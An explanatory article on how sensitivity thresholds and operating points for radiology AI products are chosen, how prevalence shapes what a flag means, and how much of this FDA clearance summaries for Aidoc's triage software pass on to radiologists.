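# How the sensitivity settings of radiology AI are chosen and communicated to radiologists

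## Scores, thresholds and what a flag means

Radiology AI is software that checks mammograms, chest X-rays, CT scans and other medical images for conditions such as breast cancer, bleeding inside the skull, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs. It computes a score for each scan and flags the scan if the score reaches a cut-off called the threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers or vendors typically fix this trade-off in advance, and that hospitals may be unable to adjust it for their own patients.

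### From scan to score to flag

The score usually comes from a neural network. Developers train the network on many images with known findings, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match those findings as closely as possible. The chest X-ray system that Rudolph and colleagues tested rescales each new image to a standard size, runs it through the network, and returns suspicious regions with a confidence score for each type of finding.

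Scores commonly run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the threshold turns them into a positive or negative result. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), a guide for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of a scan that a model scores at 0.6, which is positive if the threshold is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7.

A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease only if the developer has calibrated the model, so that about 60% of the scans with that score show the disease. The chest X-ray system's default thresholds would seem low if read as probabilities. They are 0.145 for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), 0.185 for the dense patches that suggest pneumonia (consolidation), 0.208 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0.089 for nodules. A score of 0.15 therefore triggers a flag for fluid or for a nodule, but not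 for the other two findings. Products also use different scales. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, mention one mammography program that scores from 1 to 10 and another that gives percentages, and point out that a software update can change what a given score means in the same product.

### The trade-off along the ROC curve

In practice, the scores of diseased and healthy scans overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups without error. A small early cancer, for example, can score lower than a harmless scar. Any threshold within the overlap leaves some diseased scans below it and some healthy scans above it.

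- **Sensitivity** is the share of diseased scans that the software flags. The diseased scans it leaves unflagged are false negatives.
- **Specificity** is the share of disease-free scans that the software leaves unflagged. The disease-free scans it does flag are false positives.

Each threshold produces one pair of these values, called the operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the pairs a model can reach, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. A very high threshold, at which the software flags almost nothing, sits at the bottom left. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right along the curve but does not change the curve itself. A model that guessed at random would trace the diagonal, and a better model has a curve that passes closer to the top left corner.

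Rudolph and colleagues measured this movement on chest X-rays from a university hospital in Munich. The table gives their results for pleural effusion in outpatients. The last column is the alert rate, the share of all scans that the software flags.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 (default) | 46.8% | 98.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.033 | 63.8% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
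| 0.009 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 44.0% |

The alert rates come from all 3,619 outpatient X-rays taken in 2018. The other two columns come from 200 of those X-rays, which one radiologist read as the reference, and fewer than 50 of the 200 showed an effusion. The sensitivities are therefore rough (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 32.5% to 61.1%), but the direction of the change is clear enough. Lowering the threshold from the default to the lowest setting nearly doubles the share of effusions the software detects and quadruples the number of flags.

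The same pattern appears between studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, pooled nine studies with 5,550 cancers and found a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. Sensitivity and specificity were strongly negatively correlated across the nine studies (−0.75), as expected if the studies had set different thresholds. The pooled figures average over those choices, so they are a poor guide to how any one installed product will perform.

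Published studies often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it covers every possible threshold. A radiologist who knows that a product has an AUC of 0.95 therefore still doesn't know how many cancers the product leaves unflagged.

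### Why the same flag can mean different things

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated for patients whose disease status is already known. But a radiologist sees only whether the AI has flagged a scan, and wants to know how likely disease is given that result. Radiologists can use three further measures to estimate this.

- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged scans that show the disease.
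- **False discovery rate (FDR)** is the share of flagged scans that do not show it, or one minus PPV.
- **False omission rate (FOR)** is the share of unflagged scans that do show it. It equals one minus the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are disease-free.

All of these depend on prevalence, the share of all scans in a given setting that show the disease. Writing *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for prevalence:

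PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

FDR = [(1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)] / [*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

FOR = [(1 − *Se*) × *p*] / [(1 − *Se*) × *p* + *Sp* × (1 − *p*)]

The denominator in the first two formulas is the alert rate, and the denominator in the third is the share of scans left unflagged.

Suppose a hypothetical product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show the disease. It flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags 10% of the 980 healthy scans, so 98 of the 116 flagged scans are false alarms. At a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 scans show the disease, the same product at the same threshold would flag 180 diseased scans and 80 healthy ones, if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

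| Per 1,000 scans | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Diseased scans missed | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy scans flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Healthy scans left unflagged | 882 | 720 |
| PPV | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| FDR | 84.5% | 30.8% |
| FOR | 0.2% | 2.7% |

About one flag in six is right in the first setting, compared with more than two in three in the second. The difference comes entirely from how common the disease is among the patients. At 2% prevalence there are 49 healthy scans for every diseased one, so a small error rate on healthy scans produces more false flags than correct ones, even though the AI detects most of the disease. But an unflagged scan is about twelve times as likely to contain missed disease in the second setting as in the first.

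Klontzas and colleagues examine a commercial product that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%. In a hospital where 3% of such scans show a clot, 63% of its flags are false. The product's false positive rate is 5%, which a busy reader could easily take to mean that 5% of its flags are wrong. The studies that companies submit for regulatory approval can reinforce this mistake, because they commonly have a prevalence of around 50% to keep the number of scans manageable. At that prevalence, about 5% of this product's flags would be wrong.

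Changing the threshold also changes what a flag means, even when the patients stay the same. Suppose the maker of the invented product raises its threshold, so that sensitivity falls to 70% and specificity rises to 98%. At 2% prevalence, the software now flags 14 diseased scans and about 20 healthy ones, and misses 6 diseased scans. PPV rises from 15.5% to roughly 42%, with about 78 fewer false alarms but four more missed patients. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* reports the effect of lowering a threshold. The model reads X-ray films of the heart's arteries and calls a segment abnormal if the estimated probability reaches 0.50. In the left main artery, where 7.7% of segments had a significant narrowing, a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 0.51 to 0.87 and cut PPV from 0.68 to 0.32. The researchers attribute the model's misses in the proximal segments,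 those near the start of each artery, to the threshold, because the model could tell narrowed segments from the others reasonably well.

The formulas treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the product, but both can shift with the kind of patient, even though by definition neither depends on prevalence. At the same default threshold of 0.145, the chest X-ray system caught 46.8% of effusions in outpatients and 76.3% in inpatients, with specificities of 98.0% and 88.8% respectively. One plausible reason is that inpatients have larger effusions, which are easier to spot, and more of the other abnormalities that resemble them. Because of these shifts, Bernstein and colleagues advise against simply putting a company's sensitivity and specificity into the formulas with the local prevalence. They recommend running the software on the hospital's own past scans and counting the errors.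 The formulas are still good enough to show that a flag is much more likely to be correct at 20% prevalence than at 2%.

### Three uses, and what happens to an unflagged scan

How much a missed case matters depends on what the hospital does with scans the software doesn't flag. Hospitals handle these scans in three main ways, and the 2 missed patients per 1,000 in the first column of the table fare differently with each.

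**Triage software** notifies staff of suspected urgent findings so that they read those scans sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out this category in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), after Viz.ai applied for clearance of its product ContaCT. Software in this class does not mark a location on the image or remove any case from the reading queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan. The 2 missed patients therefore wait their ordinary turn, possibly behind some of the 98 healthy patients whose scans the software moved forward. The risks the FDA lists for the category include delayed care when the software fails to prioritise a positive scan, and delayed review of other patients when it sends a notification about one.

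**A detection aid** marks or scores suspicious regions while the radiologist reads. Older literature calls it CAD, for computer-aided detection. Under the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), such software directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image during interpretation and is not meant for triage or to replace a radiologist's review. Some newer products also judge how suspicious a finding is. *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, by Carey, describes a separate FDA category for software that both locates and characterises findings. With a detection aid, the radiologist reads the 2 missed scans at the normal time, with no mark on them. Whether the patients are harmed depends on whether the radiologist finds the disease unaided. The lack of a mark could make that less likely through automation bias, the tendency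 to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other evidence.

**Rule-out** means using AI to decide that a scan needs no radiologist's reading. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for software that does this in breast screening. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes it as the first regulatory clearance of its kind. The software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and no radiologist sees them. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. The European standard is two readers for every mammogram, according to MedTech Dive. Under this arrangement nobody looks at the 2 missed scans, and they count as normal until symptoms or a later screening round bring the patient back.

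A rule-out threshold therefore has to be low, so that very few diseased scans score below it, but lowering the threshold reduces specificity and so saves less labour. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) shows that when a disease is rare, the share of patients whom the software rules out is approximately equal to its specificity. In the invented example, the share is 88.4% and the specificity is 90%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara's monitoring system sets and tracks the operating point separately at each site.

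Hospitals also combine or rearrange these uses. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a screening programme in which the software ran as a safety net after two radiologists had read each mammogram. If both had judged a mammogram normal but the software flagged it, the case went to an arbitrator.

### A flag without its context

To interpret a flag, or the absence of one, a radiologist needs to know both the operating point and the local prevalence. With the invented product at 90% sensitivity and specificity, a flag means a 16% chance of disease in one clinic and a 69% chance in another where the disease is more common. A radiologist who knows that prevalence is 2%, but not which of the two thresholds the manufacturer chose, can only place the chance of disease after a flag between 16% and 42%.

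A radiologist needs more than the score itself to interpret it. Bernstein and colleagues compare it to the height of a boy who is 120 cm tall, since no doctor would decide on hormone treatment from that figure alone. They propose showing the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) that would result if the score on the screen were the threshold. In their example, a breast cancer program has an FDR of 98% for scores of 0.2 or higher and an FOR of 0.24% for scores below 0.2. From these figures, the radiologist can see that about 2% of the women at or above 0.2 have cancer, which is low in absolute terms but around eight times the rate among the women below 0.2.

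The information needed for such a calculation is often unavailable. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products but had to use the manufacturers' default thresholds, because scores and adjustable settings were not available for both. In the United States, the legal definition of triage software excludes such information. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, the software provides no information from the image analysis beyond the triage and notification.

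## How developers choose the operating point

After a developer trains a model and draws its ROC curve, someone still has to choose a threshold, because the curve alone doesn't determine one. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) describes this choice as usually arbitrary, based on what somebody believes is an appropriate compromise between missed disease and false alarms. Developers and researchers choose using a few rules, most of which don't account for how much each kind of error matters.

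### Maximising sensitivity plus specificity

The simplest rule maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On an ROC graph, J is highest at the point with the greatest vertical distance above the diagonal, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* illustrates. The hypothetical product from the previous section has a J of 0.80 at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 0.68 at 70% and 98%. A developer following this rule would therefore keep the lower threshold.

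The rule is convenient because it requires only a set of test scans with known diagnoses. The developer doesn't have to know how common the disease is or how a missed diagnosis affects a patient. The rule gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whether the AI is used in cancer screening or in the emergency department.

Youden's J is also easy to misuse. If a researcher tries every threshold on a set of scans and reports the best J on those same scans, the result is partly due to chance, and both sensitivity and specificity are inflated. Two of the nine mammography studies pooled in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* did this.

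### Matching human readers

To test whether software could replace a radiologist, researchers often set it to match radiologists on one measure and then compare the two on the others. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, using 249,402 screening examinations from southern Denmark, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The software, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, scores each examination from 0 to 100%. A threshold of 79.75% matched the first readers' sensitivity, and 80.99% matched their specificity.

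| | First readers | AI at 79.75% | AI at 80.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63.5% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| PPV | 18.7% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers found (of 1,475) | 1,252 | 1,166 | 1,156 |
| Interval cancers found (of 558) | 39 | 126 | 117 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, after a normal result. The two thresholds were chosen so that, if the software replaced the first reader, the lower one would keep the number of missed cancers about the same and the higher one would do the same for false recalls. The Danish Health Authority had recommended such a replacement in 2022, provided the technology proved efficient, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as first reader in breast cancer screening*. Elhakim's team applied the same two rules to a different product, Transpara, on 257,671 Danish mammograms.

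The researchers arranged the agreement on the matched measure, so it is not a finding. Although the total numbers of cancers found were nearly identical, the software found about three times as many interval cancers as the first readers and fewer screen-detected ones. Some of that shortfall comes from how the study counts cancers, because a cancer is "screen-detected" only if the radiologists recalled the woman.

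The result also depends on which readers are used as the benchmark. Radiologists with less than five years' experience did more than half of the first readings. The second readers, who were mostly more experienced, reached a sensitivity of 67.8% at a specificity of 98.0%, and the full double reading reached 74.0% at 97.8%. A developer who matched the software to the second readers' sensitivity would need a lower threshold and have to accept more false recalls.

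Matching the software's sensitivity to that of one radiologist has a further problem when the software will work in a pair with a radiologist. *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm* (Dembrower, Salim and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective study from Fredrik Strand's group in Stockholm, estimated what would happen if Lunit's software replaced the second of two radiologists. It used 1,684 examinations of women with breast cancer and 5,024 of healthy women, counting the healthy ones several times over to reach a realistic proportion of cancer. The study compared a threshold that matched the software's sensitivity to that of a single radiologist with one at which a radiologist and the software together would find the same share of cancers as two radiologists.

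| Pair | Sensitivity | Examinations called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Radiologist + AI matched to one reader | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| Radiologist + AI, pair matched to two readers | 78.6% | 7.0% |

The first radiologist alone called 4.4% of examinations abnormal. Adding the second raised this by only 1.7 points, because the two mostly flagged the same mammograms. Adding software with a single reader's sensitivity raised it by 8.2 points. Matching on sensitivity doesn't limit which healthy women the software flags, and apparently it flagged many whom neither radiologist would have. This setting doubled the follow-up work compared with two radiologists, but it also found more cancers. Setting the software so that it and one radiologist together match the sensitivity of two radiologists adds only 15% to the work but gives up the extra detections.

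### Floors, caps and vendor defaults

A developer can instead set a minimum sensitivity, say 95%, choose the highest threshold that reaches it, and accept the resulting specificity. This rule suits products for which a miss is especially serious, such as rule-out software. A cautious developer requires the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the minimum, because a sensitivity measured at 95% on a few hundred scans could easily be 91% in reality.

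For detection aids that mark regions, specificity is an awkward measure because the software can put several false marks on the same image. Developers can instead cap the average number of false marks per image and accept the resulting sensitivity. Even a low cap can allow many false marks. At an average of 0.5 per image, a mammography program would make about 2,000 false marks on the standard four-image examinations of 1,000 women, although only about 8 of the women would have cancer in a population like the Danish one. High false-mark rates limited the computer-aided detection systems of the early 2000s. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a large analysis of community practice in which these systems did not improve screening accuracy and made some measures worse.

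Published studies use different rules. Of the nine studies in that meta-analysis, three matched the software to a human reader's specificity, two maximised Youden's J, and four used a cut-off recommended by the vendor or built into the model. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, this variety explains much of the spread between their results. A vendor's default isn't really a rule, since the vendor must have used some other rule to set it. None of the three approaches starts from the consequences of an error.

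### Minimising expected cost

Metz had set out how to do that decades earlier. Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used the average cost of a diagnosis to find the best compromise among errors. Keep *p*, *Se* and *Sp* as before, and write *C*(FN) for the cost of a false negative and *C*(FP) for the cost of a false positive. The average cost of errors per scan is then:

Expected cost = *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *C*(FN) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *C*(FP)

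Lowering the threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total reaches its minimum where a further small step would add as much to one term as it takes from the other. At that point, *p* × *C*(FN) × (gain in sensitivity) equals (1 − *p*) × *C*(FP) × (rise in the false positive rate). The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false positive rate, so the condition becomes:

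ROC slope = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C*(FP) / *C*(FN))

"Cost" can mean money, months of life or anything else, as long as both errors use the same unit. *Finding the Optimal Threshold* gives a version that also assigns costs to correct results. There, the cost of a false positive is how much more it costs than a correct all-clear, and the cost of a false negative is how much more it costs than finding the disease.

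The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which early detection of a slow-growing cancer gains half a year of life and a false positive loses 0.05 years, because surgery is risky for these patients. A miss is therefore ten times as bad as a false positive. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90, which in this example gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. If only 1% have it, the optimal slope rises to 9.9, where sensitivity is 42% and specificity is 99%. With the same test and the same harms, it is now best to miss more than half the cancers, because the extra false positives from a lower threshold would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent.

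This is difficult for a company that sells one product to hundreds of hospitals, because prevalence varies between them. It is also hard to agree on the relative harms of false alarms and missed cancers. Few people would want to put in writing how many healthy women a programme may recall to find one more cancer. The other rules also imply such a number, but they don't require the developer to state it.

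### The cost ratio behind the other rules

The condition also works backwards:

*C*(FN) / *C*(FP) = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) / ROC slope

A well-behaved ROC curve gets steadily less steep as it rises, so each point on it has a different slope. Anyone who picks a point, by any rule, therefore implicitly picks the relative weight of missed findings and false positives that would make that point optimal.

Youden's J peaks where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so the implied ratio of the harm of a missed case to that of a false alarm is (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, maximising J treats a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2% the ratio is 49, and in the Danish screening population, where 0.8% of examinations involved a cancer, it is about 122. Any of these ratios might be reasonable for some disease, but they depend only on how rare the disease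 is, not on how dangerous it is. A score exactly at this threshold is equally common among diseased and healthy patients, so a scan with that score has a chance of disease equal to the prevalence, and the rule flags every scan with an above-average risk.

The figures from Kühl and colleagues allow a similar estimate for matching. Lowering the threshold from 80.99% to 79.75% found 19 more cancers and, judging from the PPVs, caused about 450 more false recalls, or 20 to 25 per extra cancer. A programme that prefers the lower threshold is judging that finding one more cancer is worth more than that many false recalls. The exact ratio is uncertain because the difference is only 19 cancers out of 2,033.

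There is a decent argument for matching all the same, which is that radiologists' habits reflect a balance that the screening programme has come to accept. But the software copies only one of the readers' error rates. It has its own ROC curve, with its own slope at that point, so it can match a reader's sensitivity while striking a quite different bargain. In Stockholm, if cancer was as common as in the Danish data, matching the software to one reader instead of matching the pair would produce about 180 extra false positives for each extra cancer. (These are abnormal readings and not recalls, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Danish one.)

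When a developer sets a minimum sensitivity, the implied ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm depends on how good the product is. Take two hypothetical products whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, one with an AUC of 0.98 and the other with 0.92. Both must reach 95% sensitivity, and both run at 2% prevalence. The better product reaches the target with a specificity of 91% and an implied ratio of about 76. The weaker one reaches it with a specificity of 64%, which is optimal only if a miss is about 178 times as bad as a false alarm. Its developer has accepted many more false alarms for each of the last few cancers detected. With a cap on false marks, the developer instead gives up detecting further cancers, however many or few extra false marks each would have required.

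### Aidoc's aortic dissection software

A recent clearance document has enough detail to calculate these trade-offs for a commercial product. The FDA (2025) cleared triage software from Aidoc (file K251406) that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, on contrast-enhanced CT scans. The software sends a notification with a small preview image.

Aidoc tested the software on 509 past scans from five US sites. Three senior radiologists determined that 205 of them showed a dissection. Aidoc required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. At the default operating point, sensitivity was 92.7% (interval 88.2% to 95.8%) and specificity was 92.8% (89.2% to 95.4%). Aidoc also listed four other operating points, which it selected to raise either sensitivity or specificity while keeping the other above 80%.

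The company reports a PPV of 24.7%, which by the PPV formula implies a prevalence near 2.5%. That PPV can't describe the test scans, where 40% of patients had a dissection and about 90% of the flags were right. The table shows the results of each operating point for 10,000 scans at 2.5% prevalence, of which 250 would show a dissection.

| Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dissections flagged | Dissections missed | False flags | PPV |
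|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional 1 | 95.6% | 88.2% | 239 | 11 | 1,150 | 17% |
| Additional 2 | 94.1% | 89.8% | 235 | 15 | 994 | 19% |
| Default | 92.7% | 92.8% | 232 | 18 | 702 | 25% |
| Additional 3 | 89.3% | 94.7% | 223 | 27 | 517 | 30% |
| Additional 4 | 86.3% | 97.7% | 216 | 34 | 224 | 49% |

At its most sensitive operating point, the software finds about 23 more dissections than at its most specific, but it also raises about 926 more false flags, roughly 40 for each additional dissection. PPV falls from about 49% to 17%. Radiologists at two hospitals using the same software at different cleared settings could therefore find that about half of notifications are real at one hospital but only one in six at the other.

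Moving from the most specific operating point to the default adds about 30 false flags for each extra dissection detected, and moving from the default to the most sensitive point adds about 62. The default therefore does the least harm of the five if a missed dissection is between 30 and 62 times as bad as a false flag. Since this is triage software, a scan it misses is still read in its normal turn, so whether one faster diagnosis is worth 40 interruptions probably depends on how long that wait is. The estimates are rough because results at the two extreme points differ on only 19 of the study's 205 dissections and 29 of its 304 other scans.

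The 80% goal does little to narrow the choice. The FDA's conditions for this category, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2026), require developers to test standalone performance but set no minimum. At this prevalence, a product with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 50 of the 250 dissections and raise 1,950 false flags, for a PPV of 9%. The goal is somewhat stricter than it looks because Aidoc applied it to the lower end of the confidence interval. With 205 dissections in the study, the software had to detect about 86% of them to keep the lower end above 80%, and the most specific operating point has almost exactly that sensitivity. A larger study would have narrowed the interval and let Aidoc offer a less sensitive setting under the same goal.

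### Several operating points per product

Aidoc's other recent clearances follow the same pattern. The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in that order, for four of them.

| FDA file | Finding | Default | Most sensitive point | Most specific point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K250248, February 2025 | Incidental blood clots in the lungs | 91.7% / 91.4% | 93.4% / 89.9% | 87.1% / 96.1% |
| K251406, May 2025 | Aortic dissection | 92.7% / 92.8% | 95.6% / 88.2% | 86.3% / 97.7% |
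| K253265, November 2025 | Free gas in the abdomen | 94.2% / 94.6% | 98.8% / 91.9% | 82.1% / 96.8% |
| K252970, January 2026 | Abscess, one of 11 findings | 95.0% / 95.7% | 99.3% / 87.2% | 94.2% / 98.6% |

Multiple operating points seem to be a fairly new feature of these products. Aidoc's earlier dissection software had two additional points, but its earlier products for incidental clots and free gas had none. All four files come from one company, so they can't show how common the practice is across the industry.

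Aidoc describes each default as the point that maximises both sensitivity and specificity, but no threshold can maximise both, because one rises as the other falls. The natural reading is that the default maximises Youden's J, which is highest where the sum of the two is highest. The default has the highest J of the five points for aortic dissection, but not for incidental clots or free gas. For incidental clots, additional point 3 in FDA file K250248 has a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 94.9%, a sum of 185.4, against 183.1 for the default. For free gas, the sum is 190.7 at the most sensitive point and 188.8 at the default. At all three defaults, sensitivity and specificity are within half a percentage point of each other, and the default is called "balanced" in the two later files. Aidoc may therefore aim for equal error rates, or it may have maximised J on other scans.

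Like J, equal error rates don't take into account how much worse a missed clot is than a false flag. The clot software's reported PPV of 22.2% implies a prevalence of about 2.6%, and at that prevalence its default is never the best setting, however the two errors are weighted. The most sensitive point is better than the default if a missed clot is worse than about 33 false flags, and point 3 is better than the default if a missed clot is less bad than about 109. Together, these ranges cover every possible weighting. A few scans could overturn this result, since the default and point 3 differ by only three patients with clots and nine without.

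Aidoc's minimum for sensitivity has also changed. For dissections and incidental clots, Aidoc required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay above 80% at every additional point. In the free gas file from the FDA (2025), the most specific point has a sensitivity of 82.1%, with an interval that starts at 75.5%. Aidoc describes the requirement there as a threshold of more than 80% and counts the point as meeting the goal, though it would have failed the earlier standard.

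The product in the January 2026 clearance looks for 11 conditions on CT scans of the body, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen. Aidoc tested each on 280 scans, with an AUC above 0.95 as the main goal, and lists a default and four other operating points for each, 55 in all. The software flags a scan if it suspects at least one condition, so false positives can add up to a lot of notifications even when the specificity for each condition is high. If errors for the different conditions were independent, the default settings would falsely flag nearly a quarter of scans that show none of the 11. The share would be more than half with every condition at its most sensitive point, and less than 4% with every condition at its most specific. Errors probably cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower the two higher figures.

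### Who picks among the points

Aidoc doesn't say in any of the four summaries who selects a hospital's operating point. It lists hospital networks and trained medical specialists as the intended users, and in the two most recent summaries it explains that the additional points can increase sensitivity or specificity. The company, the hospital's IT department or the head of radiology could be making the choice.

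The division of labour between vendor and researchers is clearer in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a Scottish study of 10,889 women. The vendor, Kheiron, had defined four operating points for its product, Mia, in advance, and the researchers chose which to use for each task. In their main workflow, a fairly sensitive setting replaced the second reader when its result matched the first reader's finding that a mammogram was normal. They then used a more specific setting to look for cancers that the radiologists had missed.

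In live use for that second job, the software flagged 1,345 women whom two radiologists had not recalled. Reviewers called back 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. The next more specific setting would have found one fewer cancer and led to roughly ten fewer recalls. That is a low number of recalls per additional cancer compared with the Danish figure, mainly because a human reviewed each flag before anyone contacted the woman. About 90% of those reviews took a minute or less.

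De Vries and colleagues suggest that screening sites could choose a workflow according to whether they most want to find cancers, reduce recalls or save work. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating the software before their study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from older data at the same site. At the setting they used live, the software flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in the older data. The researchers suspect that either chance or an update to the mammography machines caused the difference.

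## What the product documents disclose, and to whom

Anyone can look up the five operating points of Aidoc's aortic dissection software, and their error rates, on the FDA's website. A radiologist who receives an alert from the software sees a pop-up and a small grey preview of the scan, and may not know that the product has more than one setting. The error rates have to pass through a manual, a purchasing team and a system administrator to reach the radiologist, and the US rules for this kind of software don't require anyone to make sure that they do.

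### What the FDA publishes

A developer that wants to sell triage software in the United States must submit a file to the FDA. The requirements for this category, called special controls, are in section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations, available online in the eCFR. They require the developer to describe the algorithm and its limitations, the test protocols and the datasets, and to report how well the software performs both at triage and on its own. Most of this information is not made public. For the dissection software (file K251406), the FDA publishes a clearance letter, a one-page statement of the intended use and a summary prepared by Aidoc.

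The summary gives sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, for the default and the four additional operating points. A purchasing team that knows the prevalence at its own hospital can work out roughly how many false alerts to expect at each. But Aidoc gives predictive values only for the default, and doesn't state the prevalence they are based on. It also doesn't publish the thresholds, so a hospital can't tell which scores trigger an alert at each setting. Aidoc reports the number of test scans by sex and by scanner manufacturer, but doesn't break down accuracy by either.

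The missing prevalence can mislead anyone comparing products. Aidoc also sells triage software for pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which the FDA cleared in July 2024 with a default operating point and four additional ones. The two products' defaults are about equally accurate, but their published PPVs differ widely.

| | Embolism software | Dissection software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (default) | 94.4% | 92.7% |
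| Specificity (default) | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Published PPV | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| Prevalence implied by that PPV | about 15% | about 2.5% |
| PPV if prevalence were 15% | 75% | 69% |

Nearly all of the difference between the published PPVs comes from prevalence. The embolism software reads scans that doctors ordered to look for clots, so a much larger share of them are positive. A buyer who compared only the PPVs would think the embolism software was much better. At the same 15% prevalence, its PPV would range from about 57% at the most sensitive setting to 90% at the most specific, but Aidoc publishes only the figure for the default setting.

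The dissection summary also contains two mistakes. Aidoc describes the software in the conclusion as a tool for incidental pulmonary embolism, which is a different product. Aidoc also reports notification times for 212 correctly flagged scans, although only 205 scans in the study showed a dissection. Neither mistake changes the operating points, but a hospital can't check the figures against the full file.

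Most public summaries of AI devices disclose little. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices, in radiology and other fields, on a 17-point scale. The average was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries had no performance figure. The information available to European buyers is also limited. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, searched vendors' websites, scientific publications and the EU's device database for information on 14 radiology products. They checked each product against 55 questions about its development, testing and limits. The median product scored 29.1%, and the best scored 60.9%.

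### From the manual to the pop-up

The instructions for use come with the product but aren't in the FDA's public file. Aidoc states in the summary that it instructs users, in the labelling, not to use the software for diagnosis and to diagnose only from the original images in the hospital's archive. Section 892.2080 also requires the labelling to summarise the performance testing, so a hospital that buys the software should receive at least its accuracy at the default setting in writing. It isn't clear from public sources whether the instructions cover the other four settings or explain when a hospital might want one of them.

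The purchasing team is probably the first group in the hospital with a reason to read these documents. It could ask which setting the vendor recommends and write the answer into the contract, though Aidoc does not describe such a step.

Once the software is installed, one of the five operating points goes live. The algorithm runs on a cloud server and sends its results to a separate desktop application, so changing the setting may alter nothing on the radiologist's screen except how often alerts appear. Aidoc doesn't state whether a hospital can change the setting itself, whether one setting applies across a hospital network, or whether the software records such changes. In the clearance letter, the FDA reminds Aidoc to document any change to the product's design, but switching a customer between cleared operating points is presumably a configuration change, which that duty wouldn't cover.

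Finally, the radiologist gets the pop-up, which according to the summary includes a compressed, low-quality, greyscale preview. The preview doesn't mark the suspected finding and is captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The caption gives the alert's intended use but not how often such alerts are wrong. About half of the alerts would be real at the most specific setting and about one in six at the most sensitive, but the pop-up Aidoc describes would look the same at both settings.

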